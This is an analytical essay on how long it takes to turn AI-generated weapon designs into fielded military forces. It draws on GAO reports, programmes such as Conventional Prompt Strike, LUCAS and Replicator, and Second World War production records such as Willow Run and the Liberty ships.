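# From AI-Generated Weapon Designs to Fielded Forces: Factories, Supply Chains and the Speed of Military Production

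## Why is a superior weapon design not yet a military advantage?

Military production is the work of turning weapon designs into weapons that trained units can use. It involves prototypes, tests, machine tools, parts suppliers, assembly plants and training, and usually takes years for major weapons. It has become part of the debate about artificial intelligence because some writers expect AI systems to design far better weapons than human engineers can. It is much less clear how soon such designs would make a difference on a battlefield.

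Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of the claim in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He has a stake in the subject because he invests in AI, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He argues that superintelligence, AI much more capable than the best human experts, would provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could develop a century's worth of military technology in under a decade. It would also automate physical labour. "Rapidly multiplying robot factories" would then give their owner the capacity "to dominate in pure materiel", with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be decisive, though he allows for "many frictions that could slow things down".

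Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. A US-led coalition with no real advantage in numbers destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, stealth, sensors and tank sights. That may well explain the battle, but the coalition already had those weapons in service, in quantity, with crews trained on them. The war is therefore evidence for the value of fielded technology, and a poor guide to the value of a lead that exists only in designs.

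In *Steel, Sweat, and Silicon* (2025), an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, US Navy engineering officer Sean Lavelle supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any work a person can do with a laptop, is only a few years away. Skilled human thinking is now the scarcest input at every step of weapons development. If AGI makes it abundant, he argues, the scarce inputs will be laboratories, test ranges, production lines and the networks that carry data back from the battlefield. An AI system might propose a new material or engine, but a laboratory still has to make and measure it, because models become less accurate without new measurements. Test ranges can handle only a limited number of prototypes. A manufacturer also has to rearrange its assembly lines, find raw materials and hire skilled tradespeople before it can build anything in bulk.

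The two men disagree about less than it first appears. Both expect fast design, and both accept that physical work takes time. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner describes factories that people run at first, then factories where AI directs human hands, then factories that robots run entirely. He regards robotics as mostly a problem of machine-learning algorithms, which AI researchers would solve, and he expects physical testing and the first round of robot production to cost "a few years of delay" at most. Lavelle, writing in January 2025, thought general-purpose robots still too clumsy for much of the work on high-grade military hardware. He gives no durations, so his article establishes where the delays would fall and leaves open how long they'd be. (A sceptic writing in the magazine Nautilus pressed Aschenbrenner on a further point: who would mine and move the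 materials for robot factories that build more robot factories?)

### The steps from design to force

A new weapon typically goes through something like the following sequence.

1. Design: engineers, or an AI system, settle the shape, materials, parts and software.
2. Prototype: a workshop builds one or a few examples, largely by hand.
3. Testing: crews fly, fire and break the prototypes, and the faults they find go back to the designers.
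4. Tooling: the manufacturer makes or buys the moulds, fixtures and machines that it needs to build the weapon in quantity.
5. Parts supply: other firms raise their own output of motors, chips, explosives and castings.
6. Production: the plant assembles the weapon and inspects each one.
7. Delivery and training: units receive the weapon with its ammunition and spare parts, and learn to use and repair it.

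Lavelle's version of the process begins earlier, with battlefield observations and basic science, and he treats it as a loop. His example is the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War. Pilots reported that the early aircraft had poor range and did badly at altitude. Engineers responded by fitting the Merlin engine, and the aircraft became a success. The example shows a difficulty for AI, since some of the information a good design needs doesn't exist until people have built and used the weapon.

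Suppose a missile takes five years to design, followed by two and a half years for prototypes and tests, two for tooling and parts supply, and one and a half for the first production batch and training. The first military units would have the missile after 11 years. If an AI system cut the design stage to one month and changed nothing else, they would have it after six years and one month. Design would be 60 times faster, but the whole process would be less than twice as fast. Finishing the design in a minute would save only about one more month.

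Saving nearly five years could matter a great deal over a long rivalry, but it makes no difference in a war that begins three years from now, because neither version of the missile would be ready. The AI system's ability to produce a hundred designs in the time engineers once needed for one doesn't help much either, because each design needs its own set of prototypes, and they all have to wait for the same test ranges.

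The example is simpler than real programmes, whose steps overlap. A firm can order tooling before the tests are over, for instance, if it's willing to scrap some of it later. More importantly, AI might shorten the other steps too, by replacing some physical tests with simulation or by planning a production line. Aschenbrenner's case depends on this, and on robots then doing the physical work.

Eleven years is a plausible starting point. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, reported in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that major American programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. GAO had specified a month earlier that this means an initial capability, so the figure excludes the time needed to equip a whole force. But it applies to the Pentagon's most expensive systems, and much of the delay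 has little to do with factories. GAO blames overly prescriptive requirements and a habit of starting programmes on technology that isn't ready. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that entered a faster route, meant to take five years, did so with immature technologies. Some of the programmes GAO reviewed are nearing the end of that route with nothing the forces can field. A government in a hurry could presumably cut some of these years without AI, and simple weapons take far fewer years to begin with.

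### Rate, capacity and lead time

People who argue about arms output often confuse a plant's production *rate*, which is what it delivers now, with its *capacity*, which is what it could deliver with full supplies and a full workforce. If a plant delivers 100 missiles a month and has a capacity of 150, a government that wants 140 needs more workers and parts, but one that wants 300 needs another plant or a much bigger one. Pushing a plant beyond its normal capacity also makes each missile more expensive, because the manufacturer pays for overtime, new equipment, hiring and training, as GAO explains in *Production Rate Effects and Breaks in Production*.

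*Lead time* is the time between placing an order and receiving the first delivery. If it is two years, an order placed on the first day of a war, however large, delivers nothing until the third year. Until then the army fights with its existing stocks and whatever it ordered earlier.

Governments can raise output in two broad ways. A *surge* is a temporary rise in arms output that leaves the civilian economy alone: extra shifts, say, or a second line in an existing building. *Mobilisation* is the conversion of civilian industry, labour and materials to war production. The United States mobilised in the Second World War, when most of its manufacturing firms did war-related work, according to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*

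*Doubling time* is how long a growing quantity takes to double. If the plant's production rate doubles every year, it rises from 100 missiles a month to 800 in three years. If it doubles every three years, the same increase takes nine years. Forecasts of robot factories depend heavily on doubling time because small differences in it compound.

### Wright's law

Factories also get better at making a thing as they make more of it. Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, described the pattern in 1936, and Ahern and Ritschel (2025) note that defence cost analysts widely adopted his method and a later variant by J. R. Crawford. In Crawford's form the rule is:

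C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

Here C(1) is the cost of the first unit, in money or hours of labour, C(n) is the cost of the nth unit, and b measures how fast the cost falls. Each time n doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−b), which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) calls the progress ratio. On an "80% curve" that ratio is 0.8, so b is about 0.32 and each doubling cuts the cost by a fifth.

Say the first missile takes 1,000 hours of labour. The second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512. Three doublings have cut the work almost in half, so the same workforce can build nearly twice as many missiles in a month. (Wright himself applied the rule to the average cost of all units so far. On his version the first two missiles average 800 hours, which means that the second takes only 600. Analysts have to say which version they are using.)

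The doublings in Wright's law are of everything a plant has ever made, not its monthly rate. The first three doublings need only eight missiles. The same proportional gain between the 1,000th missile and the 8,000th needs 7,000 more, which takes nearly six years at a steady 100 a month. Ford's M-20 armoured car, one of the products that Lafond and colleagues studied, kept needing fewer hours of labour per vehicle as total output grew, even though monthly output peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped steeply by the following spring.

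Wartime records give the 80% figure decent support for labour, but less for total cost. Across 152 monthly series, 124 of them for aircraft, Lafond and colleagues found that labour per unit fell by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative output. For the total unit cost of 523 military products, their estimated coefficient implies a fall of only about 7%. Both figures overstate the effect of experience because they attribute all of the improvement to it. When the researchers allowed for progress that would have happened anyway over time, experience accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs.

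Learning can also slow down late in a production run. In the 1950s, the US Air Force noticed that standard learning curves underestimated the labour needed for the last aircraft in a run. In *Cost Estimating Using a New Learning Curve Theory for Non-Constant Production Rates* (2020), Air Force researchers found that a curve that flattens with time generally fitted data on 169 military products better, though the improvement varied widely. They also review evidence that organisations lose some of what they have learned when production stops for a while or experienced workers leave.

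A new AI-designed weapon starts near the beginning of its learning curve, while the older weapon it replaces may be thousands of units along. If AI produces a better design every few months, a manufacturer that adopts each one keeps losing part of what its workers have learned. Lavelle wants factories that can switch quickly between designs, and cheap weapons with short service lives, so that forces can keep up with the technology. But Wright's law is a reason to choose one design and stay with it. The better policy depends on how much each new design improves on the last, and on how much of the old tooling and skill carries over.

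Some military advantages might not need factories. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND gave the US Senate the example of a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not strike back in kind. Aschenbrenner also thinks superhuman hacking might be enough by itself. Such software needs no tooling or parts suppliers. But Mitre, drawing on the history of military innovation, told the same hearing that being able to adopt a new technology has mattered more than being first to the breakthrough. For most weapons, adoption means building them and training people to use them.

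Two questions remain. The first is how fast a design can become a trained unit, both with today's factories and with whatever AI and robots might add. The second is whether the side with the better AI or the side with more factories gains from that speed. Finding that the process can be fast wouldn't settle the second question, since faster production helps whoever has the most plants, and Aschenbrenner concedes that China is better than the United States at building things.

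## What must happen between a finished design and a weapon that units can use?

Before a factory can build a design that performs well in a simulation, engineers have to draw every part and specify its material, how it will be inspected and its tolerances, which are how far its dimensions may differ from the drawing. Then they write instructions for the people or machines that will build it. Nearly all of this work happens on computers, so AI could probably shorten it more than any later step. An AI system could draft the drawings, check that the parts fit together and flag components that only one supplier makes.

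Skipping this work is expensive. The US Navy committed more than $3.4 billion to six Constellation-class frigates before the ship's basic and functional design was complete, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). After several years of slow progress, it stopped work on four of them in November 2025. An AI system that could finish such a design in weeks would have removed one cause of that failure, but shipyards have other problems. GAO found that the Navy's newest destroyers are 55 months behind schedule, up from 41 months a year earlier, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. GAO attributes the delay to hiring and supply problems as well as frequent design changes.

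Building a prototype takes materials and machine time, though for a simple weapon it can be quick. In a group of low-cost cruise missile programmes, the US Air Force went from contracts to flying prototypes in four to seven months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Going Fast to Develop ‘New Class’ of Low-Cost Munitions*. AI could help mainly by showing which prototypes aren't worth building.

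### Testing

Engineers test a weapon to find errors in its design, and an AI-generated design will have errors too. Simulation can catch some of them. The most ambitious form of simulation is a digital twin, a computer model that receives live data from the physical weapon, so engineers can try changes on the model first. The Navy hopes digital twins will reduce its reliance on physical prototypes for its next attack submarine.

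Of 48 weapon programmes that GAO reviewed in 2026, only four were developing or planning a complete digital twin, and those four were still working out how to do it. By contrast, at least 30 of 41 programmes had tested, or intended to test, a complete physical prototype in realistic conditions. An Army air-defence programme told GAO that a twin needs heavy upfront spending and that contractors' rights over their data could be an obstacle. Other programmes struggled to share data across classified networks. AI could write the models faster, but it wouldn't settle who owns the data.

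Some of the delay is a matter of statistics. Suppose an army wants to be 90% confident that a missile works at least 95% of the time. If every test shot succeeds, the number of shots it needs is:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here C is the confidence and R is the reliability. With C at 0.9 and R at 0.95, the test takes 45 shots, or more if any fail. A more intelligent designer can't reduce that number unless the army accepts other evidence, such as a well-checked simulation, in place of some of the shots.

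Firing 45 attack drones at $55,000 each would cost about $2.5 million. Firing 45 Conventional Prompt Strike missiles, the hypersonic weapon that the US Navy and Army are buying together, would cost about $3 billion and use up roughly seven years of output. The services rely instead on a few flights and on simulations. Even so, GAO's *Navy Ship Modernization* (2026) describes a two-year delay to the missile's first flight tests from a ship, after faults spoiled earlier tests. Some of the faults came from missile production and others from the software and fire controls of the Army's launcher. Officials also blamed funding cuts, which had left them with too few test missiles. AI might well have found the software faults sooner, but the program would still have been short of test missiles.

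Testing takes even longer when a weapon uses new technology. The Pentagon grades technologies on a nine-step readiness scale, and GAO generally regards them as mature at step seven. According to Breaking Defense, earlier GAO work found that moving up one step can take several years and that the steps get harder towards the top. This is one reason for the 12-year average among major American programmes. The 43 that have already reached an initial capability took 11 years on average, and 17 that haven't are expected to take about 12 years and five months. By contrast, the F-15EX, a new version of a fighter that first flew in the 1970s, started with mature technologies and moved to full-rate production within five years.

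The Pentagon's acquisition process adds more years. GAO describes programmes that fix their requirements before design begins and then spend years building to them, so the weapon may be out of date by the time it is finished. It recommends short cycles of design, test and redesign to give users a basic version early, which engineers then improve. Fast AI design would suit that method well.

Overlapping the steps is riskier. The Air Force has been testing parts of a hypersonic cruise missile while still completing the design, according to the news site DefenseScoop, so a failed test could mean redesigning key parts. AI would make overlapping less risky because redesign would take little work, but the Air Force would still have to make and test the new parts.

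### Qualification and the M1147 tank round

A weapon that works as a prototype may not work when a factory makes it. Qualification means proving that a part made by a particular method in a particular plant meets the specification every time. Changing the supplier or a machine can require repeating some of that work. Manufacturers usually begin with low-rate production, a small run that lets the government test weapons from the actual production line before it approves full-rate production.

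The US Army's M1147 tank round, which is meant to replace four older kinds of ammunition, was delayed at this stage. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, had judged the round effective, lethal and suitable for use by December 2022, according to its report *120mm Advanced Multi-Purpose (AMP) Cartridge, High Explosive Multi-Purpose with Tracer, M1147*. But DOT&E also reported that year that rounds from the low-rate production run had not fully passed their acceptance test, and the Army postponed full-rate production while it looked for the cause. The Army fixed the fault, and a repeat test in May 2024 supported going ahead. It approved full-rate production on 20 December 2024, according to *M1147 120mm Advanced Multi-Purpose round enters full rate production* (Dawoud, 2025). The failure had delayed the round by about two years.

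*Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell* (Peck, 2026) reports a federal watchdog's finding that the contractor had delivered only 1.5% of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026. The failed acceptance test explains the early years of that shortfall. It doesn't explain why so few rounds appeared in the nearly two years after approval, so something else must have gone wrong on the production line or among its suppliers. The Army is still buying the round, under a new contract that runs to March 2031, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Orders $884.9M M1147 Abrams Tank 120mm Rounds*.

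AI could plausibly have shortened the search for the fault. Pattern-finding software is well suited to comparing inspection records from good and bad rounds, and cameras with image recognition can check parts faster than people can. The factory would still have had to make corrected rounds, and the Army would still have had to test-fire them.

### Tooling and the Conventional Prompt Strike missile

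AI can help plan the tooling for a new weapon. GAO found that leading commercial companies use digital twins to plan a factory's layout and processes before production begins. They also stop changing the hardware once a basic version satisfies users, and add functions later through software. The same rule would make sense for AI-designed weapons, because each redesign sets production back. Adapting old tooling does not always save time. TWZ reported that a new plant in Texas that adapted machinery from an older 155 mm shell failed to make parts for the newer one.

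Robots that can switch between products might avoid some of this work. Machina Labs, an American manufacturer, has a $9 million contract to prove that its robotic system can build LUCAS attack drones at remote sites (Altman, 2026, *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*). If it works, forces could make some of their drones close to where they use them. But the company must first develop and qualify a metal airframe that its robots can form (Singsit, 2026, *Machina to develop airframe for US Military’s LUCAS-class drones*). There is no measured saving in time or cost yet from this project or from the digital twins, which is a reason to be careful with any claim about how much AI has already sped up weapons production.

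Conventional Prompt Strike has a different problem, poor *producibility*, meaning that the design is hard to make in quantity with the available tools, workers and parts. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, can build at most six or seven missiles a year, and the Navy says that stable production requires 12. The Navy currently plans for 224 missiles and the Army for 48, all from the same line. Building them all would take about 23 years at 12 a year, or around 40 at the present rate.

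GAO traced the shortfall to several causes:

- Each missile takes far more hands-on work than planned.
- Lockheed gives workers, some of them just out of high school or vocational school, instructions that read like engineering specifications.
- The kits of parts for each stage are sometimes incomplete, so workers borrow from other kits. In some cases they have had to take missiles partly apart again.
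- The missile needs a heat-resistant coating, and a contaminated container of it held up production.
- Many workers leave, several of them for other Lockheed programmes. The company recently raised its manufacturing staff from about 60 to 80, but a new worker needs about a year before working independently.

Little on this list is specific to hypersonic flight. Confusing instructions and missing parts are ordinary factory problems that AI could do a lot to fix. It could rewrite an engineering specification as simple illustrated steps, or flag a kit that will be missing a part weeks before anyone opens it. Lockheed is already revising the instructions and improving its control of the kits. The coating and the year of training look harder to speed up.

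Someone also has to have the authority to act on good advice. The Army spent about $6 million on a consultant who recommended ways to reach 12 missiles a year. Lockheed is carrying out several of the recommendations, but Navy officials didn't fully accept the study's findings. They also told GAO that the contract leaves manufacturing methods to Lockheed, which limits what they can change. The contract would also limit their ability to act on an AI system's advice, even if the system diagnosed the production line perfectly in an afternoon.

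The larger opportunity is probably earlier, in the design. An AI system given information about a plant's tools and workers might design a missile that performs slightly worse but takes half the labour to build. A system optimized only for performance could easily produce a design even harder to build than Conventional Prompt Strike.

### LUCAS, a fast case

LUCAS, or Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, is a single-use American attack drone made by SpektreWorks. It went from concept to development in 18 months, according to SOAA's *The Rise of America's LUCAS Drone*, and the Pentagon displayed it in July 2025. Simkins (2026) reported in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone in Iran strikes* that US forces first used it in combat on 28 February 2026, in strikes on Iran. If the 18 months ended with the July display, LUCAS went from concept to combat in a little over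 two years.

The engineers drew heavily on earlier work. They reverse-engineered LUCAS from Iran's Shahed-136, a drone that Russia also builds in large numbers and has used extensively against Ukraine. SpektreWorks already made a Shahed lookalike for training air-defence crews, and LUCAS is most likely an armed version of that target drone, according to Parsch (2025), in *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. Much of what engineers must learn about a new design through testing was therefore already known from the Shahed's use in war.

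Copying can't be the only route to speed, however. ERAM, one of the Air Force's low-cost cruise missiles, entered production 14 months after its first contract. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the stage before the contract at four months, which brings the total to 18 months as well. LUCAS and ERAM are both cheap, and probably neither needed much new technology. An AI system could likewise combine proven engines, airframes and electronics. The weapon would be quicker to qualify, because less original designs go through fewer of the slow steps, but it would also be a smaller advance over what the enemy has.

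LUCAS was also a long way from mass production when it first saw combat. The Pentagon had only dozens of them, according to Robotics Press' *DOD’s arsenal of LUCAS drones ‘in the dozens’ amid their combat debut*, a secondary account. It gives an advertised price of $35,000 and a contract ceiling of $55,000, crediting the higher figure to DefenseScoop. SOAA puts the production cost at $35,000 to $40,000. Even the highest of these figures is less than a thousandth of the price of a Conventional Prompt Strike missile. It had taken eighteen months to produce a working drone, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still planning mass production in March 2026.

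### Turning deliveries into working units

A weapon can be delivered and still not be usable. GAO says initial capability typically means that some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. After eight years, the US Army's augmented-reality headset, IVAS, still hasn't reached that point. Its makers produced nearly 10,000 of the first two versions, but these didn't meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage, apart from some that the Army may use for testing.

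Many weapons also depend on equipment from other programmes. In April 2026 the US Space Force cancelled a new ground control system for GPS satellites, after more than 13 years and $7 billion. GAO says that, as a result, satellites already in orbit can't make full use of some of their most advanced functions. AI could make a large difference to a programme like this one, because the ground system was mostly software.

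Ships are harder to adapt. The destroyer USS Zumwalt needed new launch tubes to carry Conventional Prompt Strike, and shipyard workers had to cut out more cable than planned to fit them. The Navy added 230,000 hours of work to the contract for this and other unplanned jobs. It also rearranged the schedule, partly to give the crew more time to get used to the ship. The first test launch from the ship has moved from 2025 to 2027.

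A shortage of spare parts can take a working weapon out of service. Key parts for the power system on Zumwalt-class ships take three months to arrive, so a ship without a spare could sit idle for that long. The Navy has been taking parts from the third ship of the class to keep the other two running, which has delayed the third. A more advanced design with unique parts will tend to have the same weakness, unless somebody builds the spares along with the weapon.

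Simple weapons need much less of this, but they still need people and procedures. Soldiers must store explosive drones safely, move them, arm them and keep a communications link to them. In December 2025, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced the deployment of its first squadron of one-way attack drones, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The announcement came five months after LUCAS appeared at the Pentagon and less than three months before its first combat use. A small, dedicated unit can evidently learn to use a simple drone quickly.

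Spreading a new weapon through an army takes longer. Doctrine is an army's agreed way of fighting, including who controls a weapon, what targets it is for, and how it works alongside everything else. Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported in *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* that in October 2026, more than seven months after LUCAS first saw combat, the US Army was still working out its plan to launch such drones at targets like enemy warships.

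AI could help with parts of this process by writing manuals, tutoring operators, running simulated battles and helping mechanics find faults. Live exercises would still take as long as before. They matter because a commander who has never seen a new weapon work will plan around the older one and leave the new one unused, no matter what its designers could prove on a computer.

### Replicator

The Pentagon tried to get through all of these steps quickly with Replicator, a programme it announced in August 2023. The goal was to field thousands of drones by August 2025, largely to offset China's advantage in numbers. In January 2025, with seven months to go and a new administration about to take office, Robertson (2025) already described the programme's prospects as uncertain in *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*.

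No public count shows that units had thousands of usable drones when Replicator's deadline passed, so Replicator is poor evidence that a determined government can go from a decision to a large drone force in two years. It doesn't prove the opposite either, because outsiders can't tell whether the factories, the tests or the training fell behind without figures for each type of drone and each unit. The LUCAS stock was still in the dozens six months after the deadline, which at least suggests that American output of larger attack drones was small.

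Deliveries have grown a lot since then. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had sent Central Command more than 25,000 systems that year, including drones and counter-drone equipment, Seapower Magazine reported. It also has a separate programme, Drone Dominance, for buying small drones in bulk. The Pentagon calls the delivered systems combat-ready, but the delivery total doesn't show how many had trained operators and a place in a unit's plans.

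Training can easily become the limit once factories speed up. Suppose a government buys 5,000 drones and wants one trained team for every ten, or 500 teams. If its school can take 50 teams at a time and the course lasts eight weeks, training them all will take 80 weeks, even if every drone arrives on the first day. The government could open more schools, but it would have to find instructors and practice ranges for them.

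### How far does autonomy remove the need for crews?

Drones that fly themselves would ease that limit. If autonomy let each team handle 50 drones, the same government would need only 100 teams, and the school could train them in 16 weeks. The gain could grow over time, because an army has to train each new operator separately but can copy new software skills to every drone with a suitable computer. Such an update needs no new factory, but it does need testing, including under enemy jamming.

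Autonomy mostly replaces the person who steers the drone. People still have to unpack, arm and launch the drones and decide what to attack. The LUCAS drone has no crew aboard, but Central Command still formed a squadron to operate it. If a launch team needs ten minutes to prepare each drone, it can launch six an hour, whether or not the drones fly themselves. To go faster, the army would need more teams or launchers that load and fire automatically, which somebody would have to design, test and build.

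The number of people autonomy can replace therefore depends heavily on the weapon. A single-use drone needs no repairs after a mission, and without a pilot it needs little more than storage, transport and a launch crew. Software could remove much of the remaining training. A destroyer's power system would still break down and need repairs at sea, so removing the crew would require robots that can do a mechanic's work on board.

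## How fast did countries convert their industry in the Second World War?

The Second World War is the best evidence available on how fast countries can fully mobilise. Governments took over much of the civilian economy for years and recorded what factories produced. The table shows military aircraft output as recorded in *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces.

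| Year | United States | Britain | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | 7,940 | 8,295 | 4,467 |
| 1940 | 6,086 | 15,049 | 10,826 | 4,768 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 20,094 | 11,776 | 5,088 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 23,672 | 15,556 | 8,861 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 26,263 | 25,527 | 16,693 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 26,461 | 39,807 | 28,180 |

The growth in American production from 1940 to 1941 implies a doubling time of about seven months. The implied doubling time lengthened to nine months the next year and 14 months the year after. In 1944 growth almost stopped, partly because the government was cutting its aircraft programmes.

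Aircraft counts overstate Germany's production because it turned to small fighters as the war went against it. The average German airframe shrank from about 7,000 pounds in 1941 to a little over 4,000 in 1944, while the average American one roughly tripled to almost 11,000. Growth rates can also mislead. Japan's aircraft output rose more than fivefold between 1941 and 1944, slightly faster than America's, but in 1944 the United States still built more than three times as many aircraft as Japan.

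### Orders and plants before Pearl Harbor

The American build-up began long before the United States entered the war in December 1941. Britain and France started ordering American aircraft in the spring of 1938, and by September 1940 Britain planned to buy more than 14,000. These orders roughly quadrupled American capacity to build aircraft engines, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, in The Army Air Forces in World War II, and may have brought peak production forward by as much as a year. Floor space in aircraft, engine and propeller plants grew from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 25.5 million two years later.

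In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year, but manufacturers refused to sign contracts after Congress lowered the permitted profit from 12% to 8% of cost. They also wanted better tax treatment for new plants that might be useless if the emergency ended early. The government ordered only 343 combat aircraft in the 100 days to 20 August. Congress settled the dispute in October, and the government paid for 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945.

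Before the United States entered the war, Time's *Production Fact Fancy* estimated that new factories for aircraft parts and engines could reach quantity production in a year to 18 months. Factories for complete combat aircraft took longer. When Pearl Harbor was attacked, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorised after June 1940 had delivered a plane, and none reached full production before 1943. Older plants, which had been expanding to fill foreign orders, accounted for most production in the first year of the war.

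Floor space soon stopped being the main constraint. In December 1942 four big new bomber plants were running at 20% of capacity or less. Machine tools had been scarce until about then. Martin's plant at Omaha had only half of its tools on the date it should have had them all. Aluminium remained scarce until the summer of 1943. Managers and engineers were scarce too. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 five years later, and one study cited in *The Production Record* ranked the time needed to build up competent management among the main limits on the expansion. AI would probably have helped most with management, since production managers spend much of their day scheduling, ordering and chasing missing parts.

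The pressure for impressive totals also reduced the number of usable aircraft. The Army spent its early money on complete planes and neglected spares, so by the summer of 1941 it had to strip about a fifth of its newly delivered planes for parts.

Faster design would have shortened only part of the time it took to produce new aircraft in large numbers. *The Production Record* traces twelve major American combat aircraft from the start of design to the 500th delivery, and all twelve designs were under way before Pearl Harbor. Those begun after 1938 took about three years on average. The quickest, the P-51, took two years, and the B-29 heavy bomber took four. For four of these later types (the B-26, B-29, P-47 and A-26), 19 to 28 months of that time came after the prototype first flew. A better design might have needed fewer corrections in those months, but manufacturers would still have had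 to build the tools, train the workers and assemble 500 aircraft.

### Willow Run

The Ford Motor Company's bomber plant at Willow Run in Michigan was the most ambitious attempt to build aircraft the way cars were built. Ford was to make the B-24 Liberator, a four-engined bomber designed by Consolidated. Workers began clearing the land on 28 March 1941, according to RallyPoint's *Land cleared for Ford's Willow Run plant*. The first bomber rolled out a little over 17 months later, on 10 September 1942, as Treml (1987) recounts in *World's Largest Industrial Plant Drew Tens of Thousands to Willow Run*.

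That was reasonably fast for a giant factory on empty land, but the plant was still far from volume production. Willow Run delivered 24 complete bombers in 1942 and 1,291 in 1943, according to *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of official Army Air Forces statistics. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* puts the peak in April 1944, when the factory built 453 aircraft in 468 working hours, or about one an hour. That was three years after the land was cleared.

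Consolidated's own plant in San Diego is a good comparison for Willow Run because it was already building B-24s in 1941. It delivered 1,123 of them in 1942 and 2,345 in 1943. Willow Run overtook it only in 1944, when it delivered 3,991 to San Diego's 2,450. A country that expected a short war would have done better to expand the San Diego plant.

Design changes caused much of the delay. Ford's methods depended on a fixed design. It stamped parts with precise, hard-wearing steel dies and divided the work into a long sequence of stations, each with its own tools. If the Army wanted a different part, Ford might have to remake a die, alter the fixtures that held the part and reorganise the work around it. Between September 1940 and December 1941 the Army released eight changes to the B-24 while Ford was still planning the parts and the plant, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest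 claim to fame*. Later changes sometimes stopped production altogether. Critics called the plant "Will it Run", and Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into waste in war production, visited twice and was unimpressed by Ford's explanations.

Truman was partly right, because design changes weren't the only problem. Ford also struggled to adapt car-making methods to airframes, and needed more help from aircraft companies than it had expected. But design changes hurt a plant like Willow Run more than they would have a workshop where skilled mechanics assembled each aircraft by hand.

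By September 1944 the plant had become very good at building B-24s, and Ford was planning to make 650 a month. The government then drastically cut its orders because the war against Japan called for the more advanced B-29, which other factories were building.

### Better weapons or more of them?

Manufacturers asked the government in 1940 to freeze its designs. The Army Air Forces tried but couldn't, because crews in the Arctic, the desert and the Pacific needed different equipment, and the enemy kept improving. As a compromise, factories built a standard model that was altered afterwards. New aircraft flew from the factory to a modification centre, where workers added armour, guns, radios or fuel tanks. The first centre opened in January 1942, and at their peak the centres employed more than 45,000 people. Some aircraft needed a dozen hours of extra work and others many hundreds. This kept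 the assembly lines moving but was expensive. The Army Air Forces did not feel able to move more of the changes back into the factories until the summer of 1944, when output was secure.

An AI system that kept producing better designs would make this conflict worse. Suppose a plant can build 1,000 drones a month, and each new design cuts output to zero, after which it climbs steadily back to the full rate over four months. Each change reduces output by 2,000 drones. With one new design a year, the plant builds 10,000 drones instead of 12,000. With a new design every four months, it builds 6,000, so the newer drones would have to be twice as useful on average to make up for the lower number. This estimate leaves out the experience workers lose with each change, which would be a further loss under Wright's law.

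Real changes are usually smaller than this, and AI might well shorten the four months. An army could also introduce improvements in batches, or keep the old line running while it prepares a second one. Software-only improvements avoid most of the problem. But a commander would still need someone with the authority to refuse a better design, and refusing gets harder when a better one arrives every week.

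### The Liberty ships

American shipyards went further than the aircraft industry in building one design over and over. The Liberty, a plain cargo ship, originated with a British mission that came to the United States in September 1940 to order 60 freighters, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler’s Blockade*. Sixteen yards then delivered 2,580 standard Liberties in four years, by far the longest production run of any ship design. Workers welded large sections together on land, and cranes lifted them onto the hull, so each ship occupied a building berth for less time.

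Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn*, gives these figures for the four largest yards:

| Yard | Labour hours, first ship | Labour hours, last ship | Days to build, first ship | Days to build, last ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship | 1,735,000 | 475,000 | 273 | 48 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 1,164,000 | 352,000 | 159 | 27 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 1,199,000 | 465,000 | 244 | 40 |
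| Oregon | 1,058,000 | 530,000 | 253 | 25 |

(Richmond also built one ship in seven days, but that was a publicity stunt. Its next fastest took 25.)

Economists long treated these numbers as an unusually clean example of learning by doing. Thompson went through the records of Calship, a yard in Los Angeles, and found other causes. The yard was still under construction when it laid its first keels, so crews built the early ships without some of the cranes and prefabrication buildings that later crews used. The $9.1 million approved for Calship by April 1941 was about a third of what it eventually received, and the later money paid for bigger cranes, more prefabrication space and automatic welding. Thompson attributed a 45% fall in labour hours over the first 20 ships to the unfinished yard, and most of the rest of the fall to added equipment. Only 5% to 10% of the fall remained unexplained,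 so learning could account for little of it.

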